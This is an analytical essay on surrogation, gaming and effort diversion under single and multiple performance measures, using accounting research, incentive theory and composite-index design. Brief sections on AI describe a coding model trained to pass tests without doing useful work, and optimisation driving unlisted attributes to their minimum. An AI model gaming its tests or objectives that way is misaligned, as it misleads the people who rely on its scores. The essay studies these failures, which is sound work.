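# Do multi-metric scorecards and counterbalancing measures prevent surrogation?

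## Surrogation, and why several measures might prevent it

Surrogation is the habit of treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. Companies turn aims such as "delight the customer" into numbers they can collect every month, and managers then start to manage the numbers. The word comes from accounting research, where *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) named the habit and described managers who "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as customer loyalty, teaching quality or the coding ability of an AI model. A measure (or metric, indicator, proxy) is a number that stands for it. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) traces the root of the word to the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri, who in 1975 used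 "surrogates" for anything that conveys information about the state of something else. Every measure is a surrogate in that sense, which does no harm until people forget that the measure only stands for the construct.

The usual advice is to add measures. A company can report several measures side by side in a scorecard, or pair each target with another measure that should get worse if people pursue the target in a harmful way. Whether this works depends a good deal on which problem the company wants to fix and which version it picks.

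Harris and Tayler (2019), in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, give the standard example. A company wants delighted customers and tracks its progress with a satisfaction survey. At first, the manager in charge knows the survey is only a rough guide. After enough charts and review meetings, she treats a higher score as the same thing as higher satisfaction. So she sends pop-ups, follow-up emails and robocalls to collect more responses, and her staff tell customers that anything below a 10 counts as a failure. The score rises while the customers grow more annoyed. She does not think she is cheating anyone, because she believes she is delighting customers.

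### Confusion, cheating and neglect

Her case differs from gaming, which is raising a measure by means that do not improve the construct. People who game a measure usually know what they are doing. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) describes how workers at the Phoenix veterans' hospital, which was short of staff and where money depended on quick appointments, falsified records of how fast they were seeing patients. Workers who falsified a waiting time knew that it differed from the actual wait.

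Surrogation can also occur without gaming. Akinyele describes auditors who come to regard completing the audit programme as a quality audit, when the programme is only the minimum. They follow every rule and fake nothing, but they have lost sight of audit quality. Akinyele also describes lecturers who raise grades late in the semester to get better student evaluations, which they know will count towards their own appraisal. Akinyele calls this surrogation, but it seems more like gaming, because nothing in the example requires the lecturers to believe that evaluations are good teaching. Researchers conflate the two quite often, because the behaviour can look identical and only the belief differs.

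A third effect is effort diversion, in which people move work from what is unmeasured or counts for little to what the organisation measures and rewards. This can happen without confusion or deceit. V. F. Ridgway collected cases of it in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), which the accounting professor James R. Martin summarises. In one, production managers under pressure to set monthly output records neglected repairs and maintenance. The output was real, and the managers presumably knew that machines need servicing. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005), drawing on literature from the British public sector, likewise concludes that measurement systems can have dysfunctional consequences even when everyone involved has good intentions.

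People often call all of this Goodhart's law. Its best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law describes this tendency but not its cause. Survey scores can become a worse measure of satisfaction because the manager believes in them too much, her staff fake them, or everyone works on the survey instead of fixing the product. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for the others.

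The same article rebuts Harris and Tayler, arguing that talk of surrogation excuses executives from responsibility. On this view, blaming metrics for bad conduct is like blaming speedometers for drunk driving. That argument has some merit where people plainly knew what they were doing, but much less in the case of the auditors, who would need somebody to point out the mistake before they could take responsibility for it.

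### Where extra measures are supposed to act

The psychology behind surrogation comes from Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, who proposed a model of judgement that they called attribute substitution. Faced with a hard question, a person answers an easier one instead, often without noticing. "How satisfied are our customers?" is hard. "What was last month's score?" takes a glance at a screen. Harris and Tayler adapt the model to the workplace and list the conditions that must all hold before the swap takes place:

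1. The objective is fairly abstract.
2. The measure is concrete and conspicuous.
3. The employee accepts the measure in place of the objective, at least subconsciously.

People probably accept the substitution more easily at work than in most of psychology's examples. In the general theory the easy question may be unrelated to the hard one, but in a company somebody chose the survey because it tracks satisfaction, and management has endorsed it.

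Since all the conditions are necessary for surrogation, removing any one should prevent it. Harris and Tayler recommend involving employees in setting the strategy, so that they understand the objective even though it is abstract. They also recommend loosening the link between measures and pay, partly because tying pay to a measure makes it so visible. Adding measures affects the acceptance condition instead. Using several reminds people that none captures the whole objective, so they become more likely to consciously reject substituting a measure for it.

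The mechanism is easiest to see when the measures disagree. If the survey score rises while repeat purchases fall, the manager can hardly treat either one as customer satisfaction itself, and she has to ask what is happening with her customers. If the two measures always rise and fall together, she has no such reason to ask, and it is harder to see why having both would change her thinking.

Extra measures also do not change the other conditions for surrogation, since satisfaction is still abstract and each new number is as concrete as the old one. Harris and Tayler themselves hold that a metric induces some surrogation even with no pay attached, so a longer scorecard could give people more things to surrogate on. In two experiments, however, Choi and colleagues found that, as predicted, managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of a construct than when it depended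 on one.

Harris and Tayler's success story cannot isolate the effect of using several measures. Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group, wanted fewer unnecessary interventions for lower back pain, most of which goes away by itself in a few weeks. It began tracking whether doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending a scan or anything more invasive. The danger was that doctors would come to see "make patients wait" as good care. Intermountain had practising physicians help design the strategy, paid no bonus for the measure, and judged overall performance on many others, including patient satisfaction, diabetics' blood-sugar levels, hospital readmissions and cost. It also set the target at 80% rather than 100%, as a reminder that some patients need treatment immediately. That target discourages doctors from accepting the measure as a substitute for good care, and it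 does so without adding another measure. But Intermountain did all of these things together, and Harris and Tayler's evidence is mainly testimony from its own staff.

### The remedy comes in several forms

"Use multiple metrics" covers at least five designs, and they do different things.

Using several measures of one construct fits the psychological argument most closely. A company that cares about customer satisfaction might track survey scores, repeat purchases and complaints. These measures can give conflicting readings of satisfaction, which ought to stop a manager from mistaking any one of them for satisfaction itself. Choi and colleagues' result concerns this design.

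The usual corporate scorecard is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992 as a corrective to managing by financial results alone. It sets financial measures beside measures of customers, internal processes and learning, and links all of them to the firm's strategy. According to Akinyele, the hope that managers will "see through" the measures to the strategy behind them comes from Kaplan and Norton. The idea of balance dates back to at least 1954, when the management writer Peter Drucker listed eight areas that need measuring, including market standing, innovation, worker attitude and public responsibility.

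A scorecard of this kind may have only one measure for each construct. If the satisfaction survey is the only measure in the customer section, the manager can still treat the survey as satisfaction itself, although she can't as easily neglect product development without anyone noticing. So the balanced scorecard seems to be mainly a remedy for effort diversion, and a remedy for surrogation only where it has more than one measure of the same construct.

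A composite uses a formula to combine several measures into a single score. Someone has to choose the weights, which makes the trade-offs explicit. But the organisation is again using one concrete, conspicuous number to represent something abstract, and people can surrogate on an overall performance score of 82 as readily as on a survey score.

A counterbalancing measure is a number chosen because it should worsen if people pursue the target in a harmful way. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, argued for it in *High Output Management*, in a passage that *Leadership Library* reproduces. He wrote that indicators direct attention, much as on a bicycle "you will probably steer it where you are looking". A manager who starts watching inventory will drive it down, which is good until stock is so low that the firm runs out when demand shifts. Grove therefore proposed watching inventory together with the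 incidence of shortages. He wanted indicators that count output to be paired with ones that stress quality.

Grove was worried about well-meaning managers overreacting, not about fraud. His inventory pair works well because shortages follow fairly directly from low stock and are hard to overlook. Later advice applies the idea much more broadly. Holistics' *Beware What You Measure*, a post from an analytics vendor, pairs deals closed with customer retention, difficult engineering tasks with the rate of new bugs, and support tickets handled with a Net Promoter Score. The bug rate resembles Grove's shortages, but the Net Promoter Score is another customer survey, open to the same nagging as the one in Harris and Tayler's example.

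The final approach is a pass mark, a minimum on one measure that a high score on another cannot make up for. Parlett (2016), in *Read this book*, describes Grove's version, "gated indicators", where work stops until it meets the quality standard. An ordinary pair of measures lets the manager decide how many shortages to tolerate in exchange for holding less stock, but a gate removes that choice when a score is below the minimum.

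### Ridgway's objection

In 1956, Ridgway examined the use of single, multiple and composite measures and found that each had its own harmful effects.

His most familiar cases are those against single measures. A public employment service judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed them and placed very few applicants. Investigators at a law-enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of the month, they picked easy cases and left urgent and difficult ones waiting.

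With several measures, the person being judged must work out for herself whether more effort on one measure helps the organisation overall or does more harm elsewhere than good, because nobody has told her how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. If she is pressed to improve one measure, she can put less effort into another, so a scorecard without weights may only shift neglect between measures. Managers still struggle with this seventy years later. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* draws on two case studies in the medical devices industry, in which managers struggled with simultaneous demands for low cost, quality and service.

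Ridgway granted that a composite measure reduces the temptation to improve one area at another's expense. But he reported that one used in the US Air Force had led to tension, conflicts over roles and values, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. He mentioned no problems with his other example, the American Institute of Management's ratings of corporate managements. Martin points out that those ratings came from outside the companies.

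Ridgway's paper is a collection of cases. It did not compare similar groups under one measure and under several, so it cannot settle whether the Air Force crews would have done better or worse with a single measure. He concluded that too little was known about how measures affect motivation and that more research was needed. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, he also warned that people are likely to read even measures introduced purely for information as definitions of what matters in the job. If so, an organisation that adds a second measure only for monitoring cannot assume that employees will treat it as just information.

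### What surrogation can mean for AI

AI developers also choose between one score and several, but the word "surrogation" needs care here because training does not require a model to believe anything about what its score stands for. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs score higher. If a coding model is scored on passing a set of tests, training may favour code that passes those tests and does nothing else useful. This is gaming in the sense used in this subject, and optimisation can produce it without intent or confusion.

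The psychological case for several measures therefore does not carry over to training. An extra measure can change how a manager thinks by reminding them that no single number captures the goal, but in training it can help only by changing which behaviour scores best. One way this can go wrong is that developers penalise an unwanted behaviour and optimisation then settles on the most similar behaviour that the penalty does not cover. AI researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy", a term the blog The Inexact Sciences mentions alongside Goodhart's law.

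The people who read the scores, by contrast, can surrogate in the full sense. A developer choosing between two versions of a model, or a customer choosing between two vendors, wants to know about coding ability, which is abstract, but sees a concrete percentage on a leaderboard. Several benchmarks might help them, just as several measures might help the survey manager.

### What would count as prevention

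Suppose a support desk has a target for tickets closed, and its director adds a satisfaction score as a counterweight. If both numbers rise, customers could be getting better help, or staff could be closing tickets early and sending the survey only to happy customers. Adding a Net Promoter Score survey would not expose this if it went to the same customers. The two surveys would have a shared error, meaning a flaw that lets one action raise both scores.

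So an improvement in the second measure is weak evidence that the remedy worked. The construct has to improve, and since nobody can observe it directly, the best available check is a held-out measure, one that plays no part in pay, training or selection. For the support desk, an outside firm could phone a random sample of customers, with the results having no effect on anyone's bonus. According to Government Executive, the public-administration scholar Christopher Hood similarly suggested having third parties collect the data and auditing vigorously.

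Asking people what they believe can't replace such a check. If a manager with four measures stops believing that any of them is satisfaction, her surrogation is gone, but she may still game all four and leave her customers no better off. Another manager may keep believing that the survey is satisfaction, yet fix the product because she also has a retention target and can find no easier way to meet it.

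## What incentive theory predicts when a measure is added

The manager with a retention target may improve the product or find an easier way to hit the target, depending on how much effort each would take and how much each would raise measured retention. Economists study this kind of choice with principal-agent models. In these models, a firm (the principal) wants something done, a worker (the agent) does it, and the firm can pay only for what it can measure. The worker knows that the measure differs from the firm's real aim, and she does whatever leaves her best off, given both her pay and the effort required.

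### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard model of jobs with several tasks. Performance pay can make people work harder, but when a job has several tasks, it also affects how they divide their attention among them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

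Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when the opponents are right. Suppose the test measures the teaching of basic skills without error and nothing measures the teaching of thinking skills. The best payment per unit of basic-skills teaching is then:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much harder a further unit of one becomes as the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ / C₂₂ is how much thinking-skills teaching the teacher drops for each added unit of drilling. The formula therefore subtracts the value of the lost thinking-skills teaching from the value of the extra drilling. If the loss is bigger than the gain, the school should not reward test scores at all, however accurate the test is. If the two kinds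 of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more for test scores.

Home building is an extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her unless he puts some effort into these. He can divide his effort however he likes, and he finds effort equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If she pays anything extra for punctuality, he puts all his effort into it. She therefore does best to pay a fixed price, even if he doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he will willingly do some work without a bonus, and the result depends on this assumption.

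This is a good argument for adding measures. The homeowner can't safely reward either speed or quality now, but she could reward both together if she had a usable measure of quality.

### When pay points the wrong way

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay tied to anything other than the firm's objective generally does not produce the best possible effort, even from a worker who is indifferent to risk. In his model, the worker can use private knowledge of her situation to work out which actions will move the measure, so it matters whether the actions that raise the measure also raise value.

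Courty (1997), in *Strategy Communication and Measurement Systems*, showed that the best weights for several measures are, to a first approximation, the coefficients from a regression of value added on gains in those measures, across all the projects the worker might invest in. The weights don't depend on how closely the level of a measure tracks the level of value. A firm's retention rate may have tracked its profits for years and still be a bad target if the easiest way to raise retention is to make it hard for customers to cancel.

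*Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) treats the same problem as one of "congruity". The amounts that one more unit of each activity adds to value can be drawn as an arrow. Each measure has its own arrow, and so does any weighted sum of the measures. If some set of weights makes the sum point in the same direction as value, a worker who cares only about her pay will do exactly what the firm wants. Otherwise, the firm can only choose the weights that make the angle between the two arrows as small as possible. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) measures congruity by the squared cosine of that angle. In his model, this number is also the share of the best possible surplus that the firm achieves.

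### A worked example

In a simple example, a support desk worker can solve tickets (task 1), write help pages to prevent repeat problems (task 2), or mark unsolved tickets as solved (misreporting). One unit of effort on either task adds one unit of value, and misreporting adds nothing.

The example makes these assumptions:

- Effort on each activity costs the worker half its square, whatever she does elsewhere.
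- The measures contain no random error, and she is indifferent to risk.
- The firm knows how every activity affects every measure, and it picks the best weights.

Under this cost rule, the worker's effort on each activity equals what she earns from one more unit of it. Surplus, which is value minus the cost of effort, is highest when she puts one unit into each task and none into misreporting. Value is then 2, cost is 1 and surplus is 1.

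Measure A counts tickets marked as solved, so it rises equally with real solutions and false ones. If the firm pays only for measure A, at *w* per unit, the worker puts *w* into solving tickets, *w* into misreporting and nothing into help pages. Value is *w*, cost is ½*w*² + ½*w*² = *w*², and surplus is *w* − *w*², which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *w* is ½.

**A and a duplicate.** Suppose the firm adds a second count of solved tickets, from another dashboard but with the same flaw. The worker responds only to the sum of the two weights, so the best sum is still ½ and the surplus is still 0.25. A director who mistakes the duplicate for new information might pay ½ on each count. The worker then puts one unit into solving tickets and another into misreporting, so value and cost are both 1 and the surplus is zero.

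Suppose the firm uses measure A together with measure B, which counts only help pages. The firm gives B a weight of 1, and the worker puts in one unit of effort. Surplus rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, to a total of 0.75. The worker misreports as much as before.

**A, B and C.** Measure C counts false solutions found in an audit, and the firm deducts one unit of pay for each. The firm can now raise the weight on A to 1, because a false solution earns 1 and loses 1. The worker does one unit of each task and does not misreport, and surplus reaches 1.00. C adds 0.25 to surplus, half from ending the misreporting and half from letting the firm pay more for real solutions.

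**A, B and C, with hiding.** Suppose the worker can also spend effort hiding false solutions from the audit, and one unit of hiding cancels one unit of misreporting in C. If the penalty is *p*, she puts *p* into hiding and *w* − *p* into misreporting. The firm does best with a penalty of half of *w*, which leaves a surplus from A and C of *w* − ¾*w*². This surplus is largest when *w* is ⅔, where it equals ⅓. B adds its usual ½, for a total of 0.83.

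| Measures | Best weights | Solving tickets | Help pages | Misreporting | Hiding | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | not possible | 0.25 |
| A and duplicate | ½ in total | ½ | 0 | ½ | not possible | 0.25 |
| A and B | ½, 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | not possible | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | not possible | 1.00 |
| A, B and C, with hiding | ⅔, 1, −⅓ | ⅔ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.83 |

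In Budde's terms, the angle between pay and value is 60 degrees with A alone, 30 degrees with A and B, and zero with A, B and C. Hiding then increases the angle to about 24 degrees.

So a new measure helps when it covers an activity that the others miss, as B does, or when it detects a specific form of gaming that they reward, as C does. It helps less the more easily workers can game it too. If one unit of hiding cancelled two units of misreporting, surplus would be 0.78. As hiding gets even easier, surplus falls towards 0.75, the level A and B achieve without C. It can't fall below that if the firm chooses its weights well, because the firm could always give C no weight.

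The director can't see any of this on her scorecard, because the readings are the same with and without hiding. Without hiding, A reads 1, B reads 1 and C reads 0. With hiding, A still reads 1, but it now counts ⅔ of a unit of real solutions and ⅓ of a unit of false ones. B still reads 1, and the hiding brings C back to 0. Value has nevertheless fallen from 2 to 1.67. Budde's formula for the best weights always yields the readings that ideal effort would have produced, so the firm would need a held-out measure to notice the difference.

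### Budde's test for a balanced scorecard

Kaplan and Norton worried that if pay formulas were based on their scorecard, a manager could earn a large bonus by doing very well on a few objectives while doing badly on the rest. They proposed paying only when every critical measure passes a threshold. Budde concluded that a plain weighted sum need not have this flaw if the scorecard is balanced in a precise sense.

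Under his definition, nobody can change one measure without also changing another measure or value itself. In the example, A and B don't meet this definition, because misreporting raises A and affects nothing else. Adding C fixes this, because misreporting then changes two measures. But if hiding is also possible, the three measures fail the definition, because hiding changes only C.

Budde proves that a balanced scorecard can produce ideal effort from a worker who is indifferent to risk. His additional condition, minimality, is that no measure's response to effort can be worked out from the responses of the others. He presents it as needed only to show that every measure should get some weight, but it seems to be necessary for the main result too. A measure and its exact duplicate pass the balance test, because nothing can move one without moving the other, yet they yield only 0.25. Two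 measures with a shared error can therefore look balanced just because they move together.

Balance in Budde's sense is also very hard to achieve. A firm would have to anticipate every way of raising one measure without creating value, including ways workers invent after it introduces the scorecard.

Budde adds that a court can enforce a bonus tied to audited profit more easily than one tied to a customer survey. If even one measure in a balanced and minimal scorecard can't go into an enforceable contract, a formula alone no longer produces ideal effort. The firm can close the gap with a discretionary bonus if the worker trusts the firm to pay it. In Budde's numerical example, the enforceable measure alone achieves 90% of the best surplus, and the bonus needed for the remainder is a tenth of what a purely discretionary scheme would require. The smaller bonus is easier to trust because the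 firm has less to gain by breaking its promise.

### Noise makes each measure more expensive

So far the measures have had no random error. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* shows how congruity and noise together determine the surplus. Noise matters a good deal when workers dislike risk, because a worker whose pay depends on a noisy measure can lose money through bad luck and wants compensation for that risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the compensation is half her risk aversion times the variance of her pay. When errors are independent, every measure with a weight adds variance to her pay, so the compensation grows with the number of measures and the firm responds by reducing the weights.

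If the tasks are also independent, the best weight on a measure is its value per unit of effort divided by 1 + *rcσ*², where *r* is risk aversion, *c* is how fast the cost of effort rises and *σ*² is the variance of the error. If *rσ*² equals 1 for every measure in the support-desk example, the weight on B falls from 1 to ½. A alone yields 0.17, A and B together yield 0.42, and all three measures yield 0.45 if hiding is impossible. C therefore adds only 0.03, compared with 0.25 without noise. The best penalty for false solutions falls from 1 to 0.2 because the audit sometimes flags honest ones.

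If the duplicate count of solved tickets has independent random errors, averaging it with the first count reduces the noise and raises surplus from 0.17 to 0.20. The worker still gets paid for false solutions, because both counts include them.

Noise in one measure can also weaken the pay attached to another. In the support-desk example, effort on one task never makes the other harder, but real tasks usually compete for time. If B is too noisy to carry much weight, strong pay for A draws the worker away from help pages, so the firm has to cut the weight on A as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out another problem when people dislike an activity from the first minute. To get any effort, the firm must then pay above some minimum rate, which exposes the worker to a minimum amount of risk however little she does. For a minor activity, this may cost the firm more than the activity is worth.

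### Attributes left out of an AI objective

Designers of AI systems can also reward only what they can specify, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares writing reward functions to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom studied. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but includes only some of them in the objective she gives an AI system. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and the system raises its score as far as it can.

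They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a named attribute, so it would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their stronger result needs two further assumptions:

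- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute bring this about, given some technical conditions.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Then, for any level of welfare, optimising a fixed and incomplete objective will eventually take the person below that level if the minimum is low enough. Choosing different attributes or a different optimisation method does not prevent this.

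Their illustration is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes for these two, welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair.

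If no attribute can fall below zero and all those in the objective count equally, each attribute added to the objective raises total welfare. The system ends with a total of 10 when the objective contains one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. But if an omitted attribute can fall far below zero, including three of the four offers no protection, because the system can ruin the fourth. Neglect in the support-desk example was milder. When the firm paid only for A, nobody wrote help pages, but nobody deleted the existing ones to save time either.

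Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies besides a longer list of measures. A designer could forbid the system to change the omitted attributes. Every gain in score would then be a real gain, but she would need control over things that nobody has listed. She could also keep revising the objective, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment and letting the system work briefly. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the system wastes no resources and works slowly relative to how often she checks. If it might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

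Adding a term to an objective can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an objective that gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards the real goal. The goal itself carries a far larger reward, but reaching it commits the system to a very long time in an ordinary state, so the system gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step. Balanced scorecards contain many such steps, like staff training, which firms value mainly because they should lead to profit later.

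### Hiring for what the measures miss

Some things are hard to measure, however many metrics a firm adds. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else, with weaker ones. A chief executive who must split a budget between profit and environmental impact can't divide the work this way, because the split is a single decision.

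For this case, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, find that firms do best to hire a manager who cares more than the firm does about impact, the poorly measured activity. In their model, the manager knows things about both activities that the firm does not. Tying her pay strongly to profit makes her use that knowledge, but it also tilts her towards profit. The firm can't correct the tilt by paying more for measured impact, because she would then pursue the impact score rather than impact itself. If she already leans towards impact, however, her own preference offsets the tilt in place of an accurate measure, and the firm can keep her pay strongly tied to profit.

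Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, add that better measurement of impact makes a biased manager less useful, so a new measure and a biased manager are substitutes. But too strong a bias does harm, and a manager who shares the firm's priorities is better if the measures are perfect or useless, or if she knows nothing that the firm doesn't.

The model could explain why firms that claim environmental aims often tie executive pay almost entirely to the share price. But a firm that stated such aims only for appearance would pay its executives the same way, so the pay pattern alone is weak evidence for the model.

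### Why these models leave surrogation out

All the workers and managers in these models know the difference between the measure and the real aim, and they choose their actions with that in mind. The models therefore explain gaming and effort diversion, but not surrogation. A support worker who had come to believe that closing a ticket means helping the customer would not think there was anything to hide from an audit.

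The firm doesn't surrogate either, and the results depend on that. If the director believed that A was value itself, she would give it a weight of 1, and the surplus from A alone would be zero instead of 0.25.

The two accounts also differ on measures that don't affect pay. In the incentive model of the support desk, adding a measure with a weight of zero changes nothing, because the worker has no reason to look at it. On Harris and Tayler's account, it could still remind her that the ticket count isn't the whole of good support. Incentive models also can't produce the drop in surrogation that Choi and colleagues found, because nobody in them mistakes the measure for the goal.

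## How averages, minimums and pass marks respond to gaming

In the support-desk example, pay was a weighted sum of the measures, so an extra unit on a measure earned the same amount whether that measure was high or low. Under other formulas, the reward for an extra unit depends on the measure's level, so the choice of formula affects which measure people work on next and which one they game.

### Where the next ten points go

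Suppose a support desk scores 90 out of 100 on speed and 30 on quality, and its director wants to combine them into one score. She could use the arithmetic mean (add the scores and halve the total), the geometric mean (multiply them and take the square root) or the minimum (the lower of the two).

| Speed and quality | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 30 | 60 | 52.0 | 30 |
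| 100 and 30 | 65 | 54.8 | 30 |
| 90 and 40 | 65 | 60.0 | 40 |
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 44.7 | 20 |

Under the arithmetic mean, ten more points on either measure add five to the overall score, so staff will work on whichever measure is easier to raise. Under the geometric mean, the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to the measure's current score, so a point of quality is worth three times as much as a point of speed. Staff would still work on speed if the effort needed to gain one point of quality could gain them more than three points of speed. Under the minimum, extra speed adds nothing to the overall score until quality reaches the same level as speed.

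The last row matters most for counterbalancing measures. In it, staff have hurried, and quality has fallen by as much as speed has risen. The arithmetic mean hasn't changed, so under that formula the quality measure does little to discourage hurrying. The other two formulas give a lower score.

However, the formulas that do most to stop staff neglecting the weak measure also reward them most for gaming it, because all the formulas count false points the same as real ones. If staff gain ten false points of quality by surveying only happy customers, the total rises by 5 under the arithmetic mean, 8 under the geometric mean and 10 under the minimum.

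Random error also tends to lower the minimum. If five measures all have a true score of 60 and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest reading will average about 48. Staff could spend each month trying to improve whichever measure happened to come out worst.

### Compensation and the Human Development Index

Statisticians who build composite indices call this problem compensation, meaning that a surplus on one indicator can make up for a deficit on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that arithmetic means allow compensation at a constant rate, while geometric means make compensation harder when scores are low. Countries with low scores therefore tend to prefer arithmetic means, even though a geometric mean would give them more reason to work on their weak areas.

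The handbook also points out that people misread weights as measures of importance. In both kinds of mean, a weight sets the rate at which a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. If no amount of economic growth should make up for environmental damage, neither mean is suitable. The handbook suggests methods that compare countries by their order on each indicator, so that a huge lead counts for no more than a narrow one.

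The best-known index to change its formula is the Human Development Index, which combines health, knowledge and standard of living. In 2010 its publisher, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with a geometric mean, so that a high achievement in one dimension would make up less for a low one in another (*Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development*, 2010). UNDP changed several indicators at the same time, but according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the new mean altered the trade-offs most. The new index penalises both low and uneven achievement, whereas the old one did not respond to unevenness (Zambrano, *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index*, 2011). UNDP still uses the geometric mean (Our World in Data, *Human Development Index*, 2025).

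*The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), criticised the new method for calculating the Human Development Index (HDI) because it made Africa look worse. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* replied that people should judge the method by its principles, not by whether they like the results. The reply seems right, but those principles include a value judgement about how much income should make up for a shorter life, which statistics can't settle.

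UNDP gave substitution, not gaming, as its reason for the new formula, and a new formula does not fix a flawed indicator. For example, UNDP acknowledges that one of the schooling indicators does not account for repeated grades. A country whose knowledge score is its lowest now gains more from each extra year of schooling, even if pupils spend that year repeating a grade.

### Just above the threshold

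A pass mark prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a score below the mark on another. Suppose the director pays a bonus for speed only if quality reaches 60. A team at 58 has a lot to gain from two more points, real or faked. A team at 30 may decide that 60 is out of reach and ignore quality, while a team at 75 can let quality slip by 15 points and still qualify for the bonus. Gaming should therefore concentrate among teams that would otherwise fall just short. If the records show many teams at 60 or 61 and hardly any at 58 or 59, the director has reason to suspect gaming.

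Manheim (2023) argues in *Building less-flawed metrics* that many failures come from pushing a measure too hard, and that a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, relieves some of this pressure. For example, salespeople who get a bonus for hitting a target have less reason to steal credit or badger customers than those who earn more with every sale.

But the limit can become a target. Manheim repeats Steven Shorrock's example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log these hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before. Fixed standards also give nobody a reason to do more than meet them. Manheim blames this for the failure of some climate schemes, in which countries that had met their emissions targets could sell credits to those that had not.

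Requiring several pass marks is stricter than it looks, because a chance error on any one of them can cause a failure. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes that regulators permit a high-risk AI system only if it reaches the required score on each of five dimensions, such as risk and human control. A system that deserves to pass, and has a 90% chance of doing so on each of five independent tests, will pass all five only 59% of the time. For safety-critical uses, Saparning would require the lower end of each score's margin of error to clear the threshold, which would reduce lucky passes but also lead regulators to refuse more systems that deserve to pass. Saparning doesn't test whether vendors could game the proposed scheme.

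### Shared error

The usual statistical argument for averaging is that errors cancel out. How well they cancel depends on whether the measures make the same mistakes.

Suppose a firm is choosing between candidates and has *k* measures of the same ability. Each measure equals the candidate's true ability plus an error with variance *s*², and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two measures. The variance of the sum of the errors has *k* terms of size *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of size *rs*². Dividing by *k*² gives the error variance of the average:

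*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

Adding measures shrinks (1 − *r*)/*k* but does not change *r*. In the table, *s*² and the variance of true ability are both set to 1. If errors are normally distributed, the share of a candidate's lead over the average that is real equals the variance of true ability divided by the total variance.

| Measures | Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Share of a high score that is real |
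|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

If the firm selects someone who scores 3 points above average on five measures with independent errors, she is probably about 2.5 points better than average. If the errors correlate at 0.6, she is about 1.8 points better, compared with 1.5 for the same score on a single measure. Two measures with independent errors are better than any number of measures whose errors correlate at 0.6.

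The firm can't detect this by checking whether its measures agree, because shared errors make them agree more. In the example, the correlation between any two measures is 0.5 when their errors are independent and 0.8 when the errors correlate at 0.6. Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for how consistently several indicators describe one thing, rises from 0.83 to 0.95, while the share of a high score that is real falls from 0.83 to 0.60.

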